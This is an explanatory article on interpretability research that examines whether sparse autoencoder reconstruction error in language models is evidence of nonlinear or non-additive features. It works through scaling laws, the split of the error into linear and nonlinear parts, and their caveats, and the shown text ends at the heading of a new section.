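# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error as evidence of nonlinear or non-additive features

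## What does a sparse autoencoder assume, and what does its error measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It rebuilds each snapshot of the activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary it has learned. The rebuilt version never exactly matches the original, and the difference is the SAE's reconstruction error. Since about 2024, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their inner workings, have disagreed about what this error contains. It may come only from an imperfect fit, or it may also include things that the network represents in some way other than by adding directions together. If it does include such things, the most common account of how networks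 store information is incomplete.

### Activations, features and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation $x$, which has a few thousand entries in the models that SAE researchers usually study. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that the text is in French, that it mentions a dog, or that a number should come next. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to a text, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it. We then need to explain how an activation encodes the feature's value.

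The usual answer comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $a_i$, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the value $f_i$ of its feature:

$$x = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + \dots + f_M a_M$$

The features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature values to activation, is linear. The sum can also include more features than the activation has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and they demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions but for far more that are nearly perpendicular, and if few features are present at once, their overlaps interfere little.

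The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that trained networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022, and found that its meaning varies between papers. The most important distinction here is the one Lewis Smith drew in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) between a weak form of the LRH, in which some or many of a network's features are directions, and a strong form, in which "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith thought the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many features that are directions is poor evidence that there is no other kind. In a later review of the essay, Smith wished the title had said outright that the strong hypothesis is wrong.

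SAE error can count as evidence only against the strong form. The weak form requires only that some features be directions, and a dictionary that reconstructs most of an activation has presumably found some. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is hard to falsify at all.

Even the strong form is ambiguous, because whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features, as Elhage and colleagues themselves remarked. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives an example from work by Neel Nanda and others on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The researchers used linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to read a property off the activation. The probes reached 99% accuracy at telling whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, but only 62 to 75% at telling black pieces from white ones. A researcher who had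 tested only for black and white could have concluded that the representation was nonlinear.

### How the reconstruction works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the general form as

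$$h(x) = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x) = W_{dec}\,h(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $h(x)$ belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE with its own direction, which is a column of $W_{dec}$. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and it is much larger than the dimension of $x$. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by that latent's entry in $h(x)$, adds up the results, and adds a fixed offset $b_{dec}$. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

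$$\|x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\|^2 + S(h(x))$$

where $S$ is a penalty that discourages the use of many latents at once. The function $\sigma$ decides which latents stay on. In a TopK SAE it keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, which makes a penalty unnecessary, so $S = 0$. In a JumpReLU SAE each latent has a learned threshold: an entry above the threshold passes unchanged, an entry below it becomes zero, and $S$ is proportional to the number of entries that survive. A JumpReLU SAE can therefore use more latents on one token than on another. The average number in use per token is L0, which for a TopK SAE is simply $k$.

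A toy case shows where error comes from. Take activations with two entries and an SAE of width three, whose latents have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Let the encoder read $x$ along those same directions, with no offsets, and let $k = 1$. For $x = (3, 1)$ the three readings are 3, 1 and 2.6. The first latent wins, the reconstruction is $(3, 0)$, and the error is $(0, 1)$. Four tokens give:

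| Activation | Latent kept | Reconstruction | Error | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 × (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 × (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 4) | 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| (6, 1) | 6 × (1, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 10 |

The standard score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. Here the mean is $(3, 2)$ and the FVU is 2/24, or about 8%. Many papers report the variance explained, $R^2 = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$, which here is about 92%.

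The missing vector, $(0, 1)$, is the second latent's own direction, so nothing about it is nonlinear. The dictionary had the right direction, but the budget of one latent left no room for it. A budget of two would not help this particular encoder either. For $(3, 1)$ it would keep the readings 3 and 2.6, and the sum would overshoot to $(4.56, 2.08)$, although 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) is exact. Training would find better encoder weights than these, but the same weights have to work for every combination of latents.

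FVU is an average in which each direction counts in proportion to its variance, and in real models that can mislead badly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the effect of massive activations, unusually large values that occur in a few entries of the vector and at a few token positions. Because of them, a single direction can hold between 70 and 99.9% of all the variance in a model's middle layers. If that direction's share is $w_1$ and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

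$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside that direction}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 - w_1}$$

On the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, so the total-variance figure understated the error there by a factor of about 890. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active latents missed 12 to 33% of this remaining variance. An SAE can therefore have a small FVU and still leave a good deal of activity unexplained, and two models' scores are hard to compare without knowing how the variance is spread over directions.

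### Three properties under one word

The word "linear" in the LRH covers at least three properties. A code is additive if the activation is the sum of one vector for each feature present. A feature is linearly accessible if a linear map can read its value from the activation. A feature is one-dimensional if a single direction, scaled up or down, can represent it. An SAE relies on all three. Its decoder can only add vectors, and it gives each latent one direction. Its encoder applies a linear map and a threshold to the activation, which works well only if features are close to linearly accessible.

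Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded in 2024 that the paper's definition had mixed up two of the three. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that year, "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?", Olah proposed keeping the word "linear" for features that behave linearly in the mathematical sense, whatever their dimension. The first condition is that composition is addition, meaning that when features occur together, their vectors add. The second is that intensity is scaling, meaning that a longer vector in the same direction represents more of the same feature, not a different one. Onion representations, which encode a token's place in a sequence by the size of its vector, do not fit the second condition well. Olah also considered requiring that features be "almost linearly readable" but was unsure whether this belonged in the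 definition.

The choice reflects Olah's view that most interpretability methods can adapt with little change if some features need several dimensions, but that "it's back to the drawing board" if features do not add.

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, in a plane of its own, and adds the resulting vector to everything else in the activation. The code is additive, but the feature needs two dimensions. Lee and colleagues list reports of such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and treat them as counterexamples to the strong LRH, but by Olah's definition such a circle can count as linear. Readability is also awkward for multidimensional features like this one, because neighbouring days point in similar directions. If a reading along Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, it gives 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday.

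Additivity without linear access needs only one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take two independent features that are each either 0 or 1, and store them as

$$x = f_1 - f_2$$

The activation is a sum of two scaled directions, $+1$ and $-1$, but the best linear estimate of either feature has an $R^2$ of only one half, however rare the features are. If each feature is present 1% of the time, an estimate that sets negative values to zero reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.99. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the activation is the same as when neither is present.

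Garg and colleagues proved that the gap between storing features additively and reading them linearly is a general one. Suppose that at most $k$ of $M$ features are present at once. Classical results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that an activation of dimension on the order of $k \log(M/k)$ can hold all the features in an additive code, provided that the reader may use a nonlinear search to get them out. If the reader has to be linear, the dimension must grow at least as fast as

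$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{M}{k}$$

and on the order of $k^2 \log M$ is enough. Logarithms aside, ten times as many simultaneous features cost ten times the dimension in one case and a hundred times in the other. Nor does an offset and a simple nonlinearity on top of the linear reader change the count by much, and an SAE's encoder is a reader of roughly that sort. So a network could store its features in a perfectly additive code that an SAE's encoder would still misread.

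The reverse can happen too. Let two features, each 0 or 1, produce the activation

$$x = (f_1,\; f_2,\; f_1 f_2)$$

A linear map can read either feature exactly, from the first or second entry. But the first feature alone gives $(1, 0, 0)$, the second alone gives $(0, 1, 0)$, and the two together give $(1, 1, 1)$, which is not the sum. Something like this seems to occur in practice. *Beyond Decodability* found that the features of vision models trained from scratch could often be read linearly even though the representation itself lacked a linear structure. So although researchers often cite high linear probe accuracy in favour of the LRH, it does not establish that the code is additive.

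### What a non-additive feature would be

That last example contains the kind of feature at issue. Write $x_0$ for the activation when neither of two features is present, $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the activations when one of them is, and $x_{AB}$ for the activation when both are. The features are additive if

$$x_{AB} - x_0 = (x_A - x_0) + (x_B - x_0)$$

and non-additive if the two sides differ. In the example they differ by $(0, 0, 1)$.

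A network might well need more than a sum of feature vectors to represent relationships. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the success of feature vectors is incomplete without an account of how, or whether, networks combine them to do this. For example, the sum of the vectors for red, blue, circle and square is the same for a red circle beside a blue square as for a blue circle beside a red square.

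The obvious reply is to count the combination as another feature. If "both present" has its own direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, the code is additive again. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that even their own examples of nonlinear representations could be seen as linear ones "with more exotic features". In the comments on the essay, Smith called this kind of reply a common move and noted that it works by making the idea of a feature vaguer. It can also require many extra features. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and a hypothesis that needs a separate direction for a large share of them explains little about how the network is organised.

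A non-additive code need not produce reconstruction error, because an SAE can learn a separate latent for each combination of features without being designed to. Smith's essay describes a hypothetical model that represents coloured shapes with three colours and three shapes. Six directions are enough to describe them, but a wide enough SAE may learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape. If the model represented red circles as more than the sum of red and circle, the red-circle latent could capture the difference and leave no error. In the extreme, an SAE could learn one latent for every data point, and its error would be zero whether or not the code was additive.

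### The name "dark matter"

In a second note in the same Anthropic update, Olah borrowed the term "dark matter" from astronomy, where it refers to matter that nobody can observe directly but whose effects are visible. Anthropic had trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features in Claude, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there, but the SAE had no features for them. Olah guessed that at least a hundred times as many features remained unresolved, and that most were too rare for an SAE ever to resolve. Nothing in his argument implies that these missing features are anything other than ordinary directions.

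Later that year Engels and colleagues used the phrase for a measurable quantity, the variance in the activations that an SAE leaves unexplained. The analogy fits because the SAE does not show what this leftover part contains, yet the part affects the language model, which predicts text less well when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activation.

Researchers have since applied the term "dark matter" to other quantities. Shi and colleagues survey several and warn that the numbers are not interchangeable. *Circuit Tracing* replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with a more interpretable substitute and graphed how the components influence one another. According to the survey, 39% of the weighted influence in those graphs ran through the part that the substitute failed to reproduce. In a related case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers got explanations they found satisfying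 for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the other three quarters count as dark matter in another sense. The first figure is a share of influence and the second is a share of prompts, and neither can be converted into a share of activation variance. From here on, dark matter means the reconstruction error, $x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)$.

### From the error to the network

An SAE's error does not seem to shrink to zero as the SAE grows wider. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that it falls along a curve that levels off above zero. They guessed that activations have a component with denser structure than an SAE's latents can capture, something like random noise. This limit is extrapolated from the widths they tried, and Shi and colleagues point out that it proves nothing about other methods of recovery. Still, it is a reason to ask whether part of the error differs in kind from the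 rest. The result prompted Engels and colleagues to separate the part of the error that a linear function of the activation can predict from the part that it cannot.

Some of the error must have ordinary causes, such as rare features that have no latent yet, sparsity limits that are too tight, and encoders that compute the wrong latent activations for an additive code. But the dictionary can only add directions, so if it fails to reconstruct part of the activation at every width, and these causes don't explain the failure, that part may not be a sum of directions in the network either.

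## How much of the error can a linear function of the activation predict?

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) were surprised to find that the error levels off above zero as SAEs grow. They had expected it to vanish, because a wide enough SAE can reproduce any set of activations perfectly.

### The constant term

They trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family until the error stopped falling, and then fitted curves to error against width. Under a pure power law, every doubling of the width cuts the error by the same percentage. A power law plus a constant fitted substantially better. For GPT-4 they also varied $k$, the number of active latents, and arrived at

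$$L(W,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln W - 0.042\ln k\,\ln W) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085\ln k)$$

where $W$ is the width and $L$ is the FVU. The second exponential does not contain $W$, so no amount of width reduces it. Setting $k = 32$ turns the formula into

$$L = 1.49\,W^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

At 1,048,576 latents, the first term is 0.157 and the constant is 0.199, so more than half of the error does not depend on width. Using four times as many active latents ($k = 128$) lowers the constant by only 11%, to 0.177. The formula holds only while $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activation.

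A wide enough SAE could reconstruct everything, so the constant presumably approximates a term that falls with width too slowly to detect at the widths they trained.

To see what kind of data could make the error fall that slowly, they trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on noise, using vectors of 768 random Gaussian numbers. The error fell with SAE width $W$ as $W^{-0.04}$, compared with about $W^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 small, whose activations have a similar dimension. Increasing the width 64-fold therefore cuts the error by 66% on the real activations but by only 15% on noise. If activations mixed structured features with some noise, the error curve would bend and then nearly flatten, much like the one they saw. Noise, which they guessed was the cause, would therefore have the right effect, but the experiment does not show that GPT-4's activations contain any, and the researchers wrote that they did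 not fully understand the constant.

The constant does not follow from the lower bound on interference in superposition. If $M$ unit-length feature directions share $n < M$ dimensions, the squared overlaps between them add up to at least $M(M-n)/n$, so some interference is unavoidable. Shi and colleagues explain that this bound limits how well a linear map can recover feature values, whereas an SAE's encoder is nonlinear and its error is in the activation, not in the feature values.

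The formula also describes only one layer of each model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling curves to 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that how fast error falls with width varies by layer. They could not estimate a constant at most layers, because a power law plus a constant has three unknowns even at fixed sparsity and most layers had SAEs of only two widths. The evidence for a constant in these models comes from the few layers with SAEs of three or more widths.

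### Regressing the error on the activation

Engels and colleagues instead analyzed the error vectors themselves. They used 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope for the two Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset, and dropped the first 200 positions of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000. The activations have fewer than 5,000 entries, so there was enough data to avoid overfitting.

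Write $e(x) = x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)$ for the reconstruction error. The least demanding regression predicts only how large the error is on each token:

$$\min_{a,\,a_0}\ \mathbb{E}\big(a \cdot x + a_0 - \|e(x)\|^2\big)^2$$

A linear function of the activation $x$ can predict the squared length of the error exactly in a simple case. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular unit directions $y_i$ that the SAE has not learned, each either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. Then the squared length of the error is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the directions present. If the rest of the activation is perpendicular to these directions, the dot product of $x$ with $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ equals that sum. If the directions overlap a little and the strengths vary, the prediction becomes approximate. We would therefore expect a high score if the error consisted mostly of missing features.

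Engels and colleagues report high scores, with $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95 across all their combinations of model, layer, width and L0. However, their plot by layer shows low scores in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few, so the range is best read as describing the layers in between. Wider and sparser SAEs generally had less predictable error sizes.

Predicting the whole error vector is harder, since it requires a matrix $B$ and gives a prediction for every entry:

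$$\min_{B,\,b_0}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|Bx + b_0 - e(x)\big\|^2$$

If an SAE ignored some subspace entirely, its error would be the projection of the activation onto that subspace. Projection is a linear map, so $B$ would predict the error perfectly. If the SAE's mistakes instead depended on which latents were active, $B$ would predict the error poorly. The measured $R^2$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across SAEs, and was lower for wider SAEs and those with more active latents. The researchers took these scores to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces, and that wider SAEs learn more of them.

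Raising L0 makes the size of the error easier to predict but its direction harder, so a score of 0.9 for size does not mean that 90% of the error is linear. The paper's abstract gives the predictable share of both together, about half for the error vector and over 90% for its norm.

The remaining regression leaves the activation out. It takes two SAEs for the same layer, a narrow one with error $e_1$ and a wide one with error $e_2$, and asks whether the size of the first error predicts the size of the second:

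$$\min_{c,\,c_0}\ \mathbb{E}\big(c\,\|e_1(x)\|^2 + c_0 - \|e_2(x)\|^2\big)^2$$

Engels and colleagues ran this on every pair among seven SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with widths from about 16,000 to a million. The scores were high for every pair, though lower for pairs whose widths differed more. Narrow and wide SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly, so a researcher can use a small SAE to estimate where a large one will fail before training it. This also counts against the idea that each increase in width fixes the errors on a new set of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged.

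### What the subtraction measures

The vector regression splits the error $e(x)$ into two parts. The linear error is the prediction, $Bx + b_0$, and the nonlinear error is the remainder, $e(x) - (Bx + b_0)$.

The toy SAE from the previous section shows the steps. Its four activations were $(3,1)$, $(0,2)$, $(3,4)$ and $(6,1)$, and its errors were $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Only the second entry of the error varies, and the best linear prediction of it is

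$$0.682 + 0.121\,x_1 - 0.273\,x_2$$

The regression predicts 0.77, 0.14, −0.05 and 1.14, where the true values are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The differences are the nonlinear error. Their squares sum to 0.09, against 2 for the whole error, so nearly all of the error counts as linear. Fitting three numbers to four tokens is bound to give a close fit, which is why real studies score the regression on held-out data. The nonlinear error is still not zero, even though the only thing missing is a multiple of an ordinary direction, because whether that direction is missing depends on which latent is selected, which is not a linear function of the activation.

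The same point holds in general and follows from the algebra alone. Put a hat on a quantity to mean its best linear prediction from $x$. The activation predicts itself perfectly, so $\hat{x} = x$, and

$$e - \hat{e} = \big(x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\big) - \big(x - \widehat{\mathrm{SAE}}(x)\big) = -\big(\mathrm{SAE}(x) - \widehat{\mathrm{SAE}}(x)\big)$$

The nonlinear error is, up to its sign, the part of the SAE's output that is not a linear function of its input. A method that kept only the 60 directions of greatest variance would be linear, so it would have no nonlinear error, however poor its reconstructions were and whatever the network had stored in the discarded directions. Engels and colleagues find that the SAE's output linearly predicts half of the variance of the nonlinear error, but they caution that this figure may mislead because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the output.

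Non-additive features could cause nonlinear error by making the SAE behave in a way no linear map can imitate, but other things could cause it too, so it doesn't directly measure how much nonlinear structure a network contains. It is interesting because of how it behaves as SAEs grow.

### The part that width does not reduce

To express the nonlinear error as a share of the activation's variance, Engels and colleagues add the linear prediction back to the reconstruction and ask how much is still missing:

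$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \mathrm{SAE}(x) + Bx + b_0\big)$$

In the middle layers studied most closely, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the amount of error that a linear function of the activation could not predict was roughly constant across SAE widths when L0 was fixed. Wider SAEs had less total error, and a smaller share of it was linearly predictable. The same pattern appeared in a sample of 100 individual tokens, where the norm of the linear error fell with width while the norm of the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

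In the other layers the researchers examined (5 and 19 of the smaller model, 9 and 31 of the larger one), nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as width increased. Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs for those layers, and the researchers call this result uncertain. Nonlinear FVU in the middle layers did fall as L0 rose, so it stayed constant there only when the dictionary gained latents and the number in use per token stayed the same.

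For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues took the SAEs with an L0 closest to 60 and fitted

$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 0.122$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the linear part at any width:

| Width | Total FVU | Nonlinear FVU | Linear part | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.122 | 0.189 | 61% |
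| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.122 | 0.129 | 51% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.122 | 0.097 | 44% |
| Unlimited | 0.186 | 0.122 | 0.064 | 34% |

Making the SAE 64 times wider removes almost half of the linear error and, by assumption, none of the nonlinear error. If the nonlinear error is constant, any error that a wider SAE removes must be linear. The researchers therefore call the part that shrinks "absent features", meaning features that some wider SAE would learn.

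On this fit, even an SAE of unlimited width would leave 6.4% of the variance as error that a linear map could predict (last row). A single matrix could recover this part, which is one reason the paper suggests giving SAEs a low-rank side channel, a small linear path alongside the sparse one. Gao's constant is therefore not the same as the nonlinear error. Its fitted value here is 0.186, and about a third of that is linear.

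The table differs slightly from a statement elsewhere in the same paper. For an experiment on one SAE at this layer, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues describe the linear and nonlinear errors as approximately equal, both in norm and in the share of the total error they explain. The fitted curves give a split of 61% linear to 39% nonlinear. Engels and colleagues do not reconcile the two descriptions, but the curves are smoothed over seven SAEs, so any one SAE may lie off them. At this width, it is reasonable to put the linear share anywhere from half to three fifths.

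### Controls

Shrinkage alone does not explain the linear error. Some SAEs systematically produce reconstructions that are too short, and the Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If shrinkage were the only cause, the error would be a small multiple of the activation, and a linear map could predict it by multiplying $x$ by 0.1. The predicted error would then have a cosine similarity of 1 with the activation. Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5, which is roughly what a missed subspace would produce if it held a quarter of the activation's squared length, since the projection of a vector onto such a subspace has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5 with the vector.

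They also checked whether something simpler than the full activation could predict the size of the error. On SAEs with 131,000 latents across the layers of Gemma 2 9B, they tried the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the norm of the activation and the language model's own loss on the token. All did significantly worse than the full activation, except that token identity did better in the first few layers, which makes sense because those layers work largely on one token at a time. In the other layers, the size of the error depends on what the model has computed from the context as well as on the token itself. The paper has no matching comparison for the direction of the error.

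### Statistical caveats

For the vector regression, the reported $R^2$ is an average over the entries of the activation. Shi and colleagues note that this average need not equal the share of the total error that the regression explains. Suppose the error has two entries, one with variance 9 and an $R^2$ of 0.2, the other with variance 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.8. The average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the regression explains only 2.6 of 10 units of variance, or 26%. In other cases, the average could be lower than the share explained. The abstract's "about half" of the error vector therefore describes an average entry. Nonlinear FVU is also defined through an $R^2$ for vectors, so the 0.122 may have the same ambiguity, which is one possible source of the disagreement at 16,000 latents.

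A more serious caveat is that the limit of 0.186 in the last row of the table is an extrapolation. The widest SAE had about a million latents. At that width the falling term still contributes 0.033, and by the fitted formula it would reach 0.01 only at about 47 million latents. Other curves are also compatible with the data. A power law without a constant, drawn through the fitted values at the two ends of the range, has an exponent of about $-0.084$. At 131,072 latents it gives 0.261, while the published curve gives 0.251. The evidence for a limit above zero in this model therefore consists of differences in FVU of about 0.01, supported by Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that their own fits also needed a constant.

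Nonlinear FVU was roughly constant over the same range, and this was measured rather than extrapolated. But this comparison is also imprecise, because it used the available SAEs with L0 closest to 60 rather than holding L0 exactly fixed. Nonlinear FVU falls as L0 rises, so small differences in L0 could hide a slight trend or create one.

The dominant directions that Delisle and Tan described are a concern here too. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, they found one that holds 70% of the activation variance, and in Gemma 2 2B, one that holds 78%. These shares cannot apply unchanged to the data of Engels and colleagues. With a 70% share, the FVU outside the dominant direction for the SAE with 16,384 latents would be 0.311 divided by 0.30, which is more than 1 and therefore worse than guessing the mean. Dropping the first 200 positions of each passage probably removed much of the problem. Leaving out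 just the first position lowered the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Anyone who repeats the linear-nonlinear split on another model would first need to check for a dominant direction.

### Repetitions on other SAEs

For Gemma Scope 2, a successor to the SAEs used here, Delisle and Tan report that the FVU outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the total FVU. They did not divide the error into linear and nonlinear parts, so their figure shows only that the newer SAEs still have plenty of error.

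O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) repeated the split in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They suspected that SAEs trained on general text use their latents for common patterns and miss specialised features, which then appear as linear error. They trained JumpReLU SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B on about 50 million tokens of medical text alone (exam questions and research summaries) and compared them with Gemma Scope. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance. The size and direction of their error were also harder to predict linearly, as one would expect if they had learned features that the general SAEs missed.

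They also report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs, which fits their account less well. They interpret the error left by the specialised SAEs as smaller and more purely nonlinear, which requires the nonlinear error to be a larger share of the total error. But nonlinear FVU, by the definition they adopt, is a share of the activation's variance. If it rose, the nonlinear error grew in absolute terms while the total error shrank, and learning more linear features does not by itself explain this.

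An increase of that kind is easier to understand if the SAE itself contributes to the nonlinear error, because the layer and the network are the same in both cases, while the SAE and its training text differ. However, O'Neill and colleagues raised the target L0 from 20 to about 650 as they increased the width. Their results therefore cannot show whether nonlinear FVU stays constant when width alone changes, which is the finding that most needs repeating.

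## What might the unpredicted error consist of?

Engels and colleagues attribute most of the nonlinear error to the SAE and do not conclude from it that networks have nonlinear features. In their account, the SAE introduces mistakes when it compresses an activation into a few latents. Nobody can observe these mistakes directly, so their argument relies on a model of what activations contain and on comparisons between the linear and nonlinear errors.

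### Three sources of error

The model assumes only the weak form of the LRH. An activation is a sparse sum of feature directions plus a remainder:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its value, which is zero for most features on any one token. The dense component, $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$, could be Gaussian noise, nonlinear features such as onion representations, or anything else that does not fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

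Suppose the SAE has learned the $m$ most common features, though not perfectly. For feature $i$ it uses a direction $\tilde y_i$ and computes a value $\tilde f_i$, and both may differ from the true ones. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation gives

$$x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{M} f_i\, y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(f_i\, y_i - \tilde f_i\, \tilde y_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

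The absent features are those that have no latent yet, and the introduced error is the SAE's error in reconstructing the features it has learned. If the feature for French text has a value of 3 and the SAE reconstructs it as 2.7, the introduced error is 0.3 along the French direction. Engels and colleagues print this term with its sign reversed, which would make it −0.3, and the three terms would no longer add up to the reconstruction error. This mistake doesn't affect their conclusions, which depend only on the term's size.

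They expect a linear map to recover the absent features and the dense component, since both are parts of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. The introduced error depends on which latents are active, and they assume that no linear map can predict any of it. On these assumptions, the linear error consists of the absent features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error is the introduced error.

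Nonlinear features belong to the dense component in this model, so they should mostly turn up in the linear error. This is possible because the regression only has to predict a vector, not decode it. Suppose a network kept an onion representation in ten dimensions that nothing else used, and the SAE ignored all ten. A linear map could copy those ten coordinates from the activation even if nobody knew how to decode the sequence stored in them.

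Among later users of the split, Shi and colleagues note that the remainder of the regression need not contain only nonlinear feature structure. They also say that the dense component is a proposed explanation and has not been identified in a trained model. O'Neill and colleagues are less careful when they ask how much of the error is "fundamentally nonlinear", because they treat the nonlinear error as a property of what the network represents.

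The curves for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B allow rough estimates under this model. At unlimited width no features would be absent, so the linear error remaining in the extrapolation, 6.4% of the activation's variance, would be the dense component. The introduced error could be at most the 12.2% classed as nonlinear. If the assumptions held exactly, any nonlinear features at this layer would have to be part of the 6.4%, along with any noise.

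They cannot hold exactly, though. A linear map separates the terms perfectly only if the absent features and the dense component lie in a subspace perpendicular to all the learned features. Activations at this layer have 3,584 dimensions, and the directions of the 16,384 latents almost certainly span all of them, which leaves no such subspace.

Noise can count as nonlinear error even when the SAE recovers a feature exactly. Suppose a learned feature is present on 10% of tokens with a strength of 10, so that its variance is 9, and every direction also contains Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. If the SAE recovers the feature exactly, its error along that direction is the noise. The best linear prediction of the noise from the activation explains only $1/(1+9)$, or 10%, of the noise's variance. The other 90% counts as nonlinear error, although the introduced error is zero. In a direction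 that no feature uses, the linear map would recover all of the noise.

The assumption about introduced error can also fail, because a linear map can predict much of shrinkage, which is an error in fitting learned features. The regression would assign that part to the linear error. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their method would then underestimate the introduced error and overestimate the dense component.

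### Is there a dense component?

Other work gives some evidence for dense structure. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined latents that activate on a large share of tokens, which many researchers had taken for training noise. These latents tend to form antipodal pairs, in which two latents point in opposite directions and together reconstruct the positive and negative values along one line. New SAEs trained on activations with the dense latents' subspace removed learned fewer dense latents. This suggests that the density comes from the network's activations rather than from SAE training. Some dense latents track a token's position, and others carry information about its part of speech or regulate how uncertain the model's predictions are.

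In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues similarly propose that activations contain a dense, low-rank component that the model needs for its computations but that sparse latents represent poorly. They add a small linear path beside the SAE to absorb it.

Neither proposal closely matches the model above. Engels and colleagues assume that an SAE cannot learn the dense component, but real SAEs evidently use latents to represent dense signals. Their definition also excludes low-rank components, even though these are the easiest for a linear map to predict.

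The linear error may also include features that need several dimensions but add little to the activation's length, as a commenter suggested on the LessWrong forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors*. An SAE would have to use several latents to represent such a feature and would gain little accuracy, so it might never learn the feature at any practical width.

### The norm test

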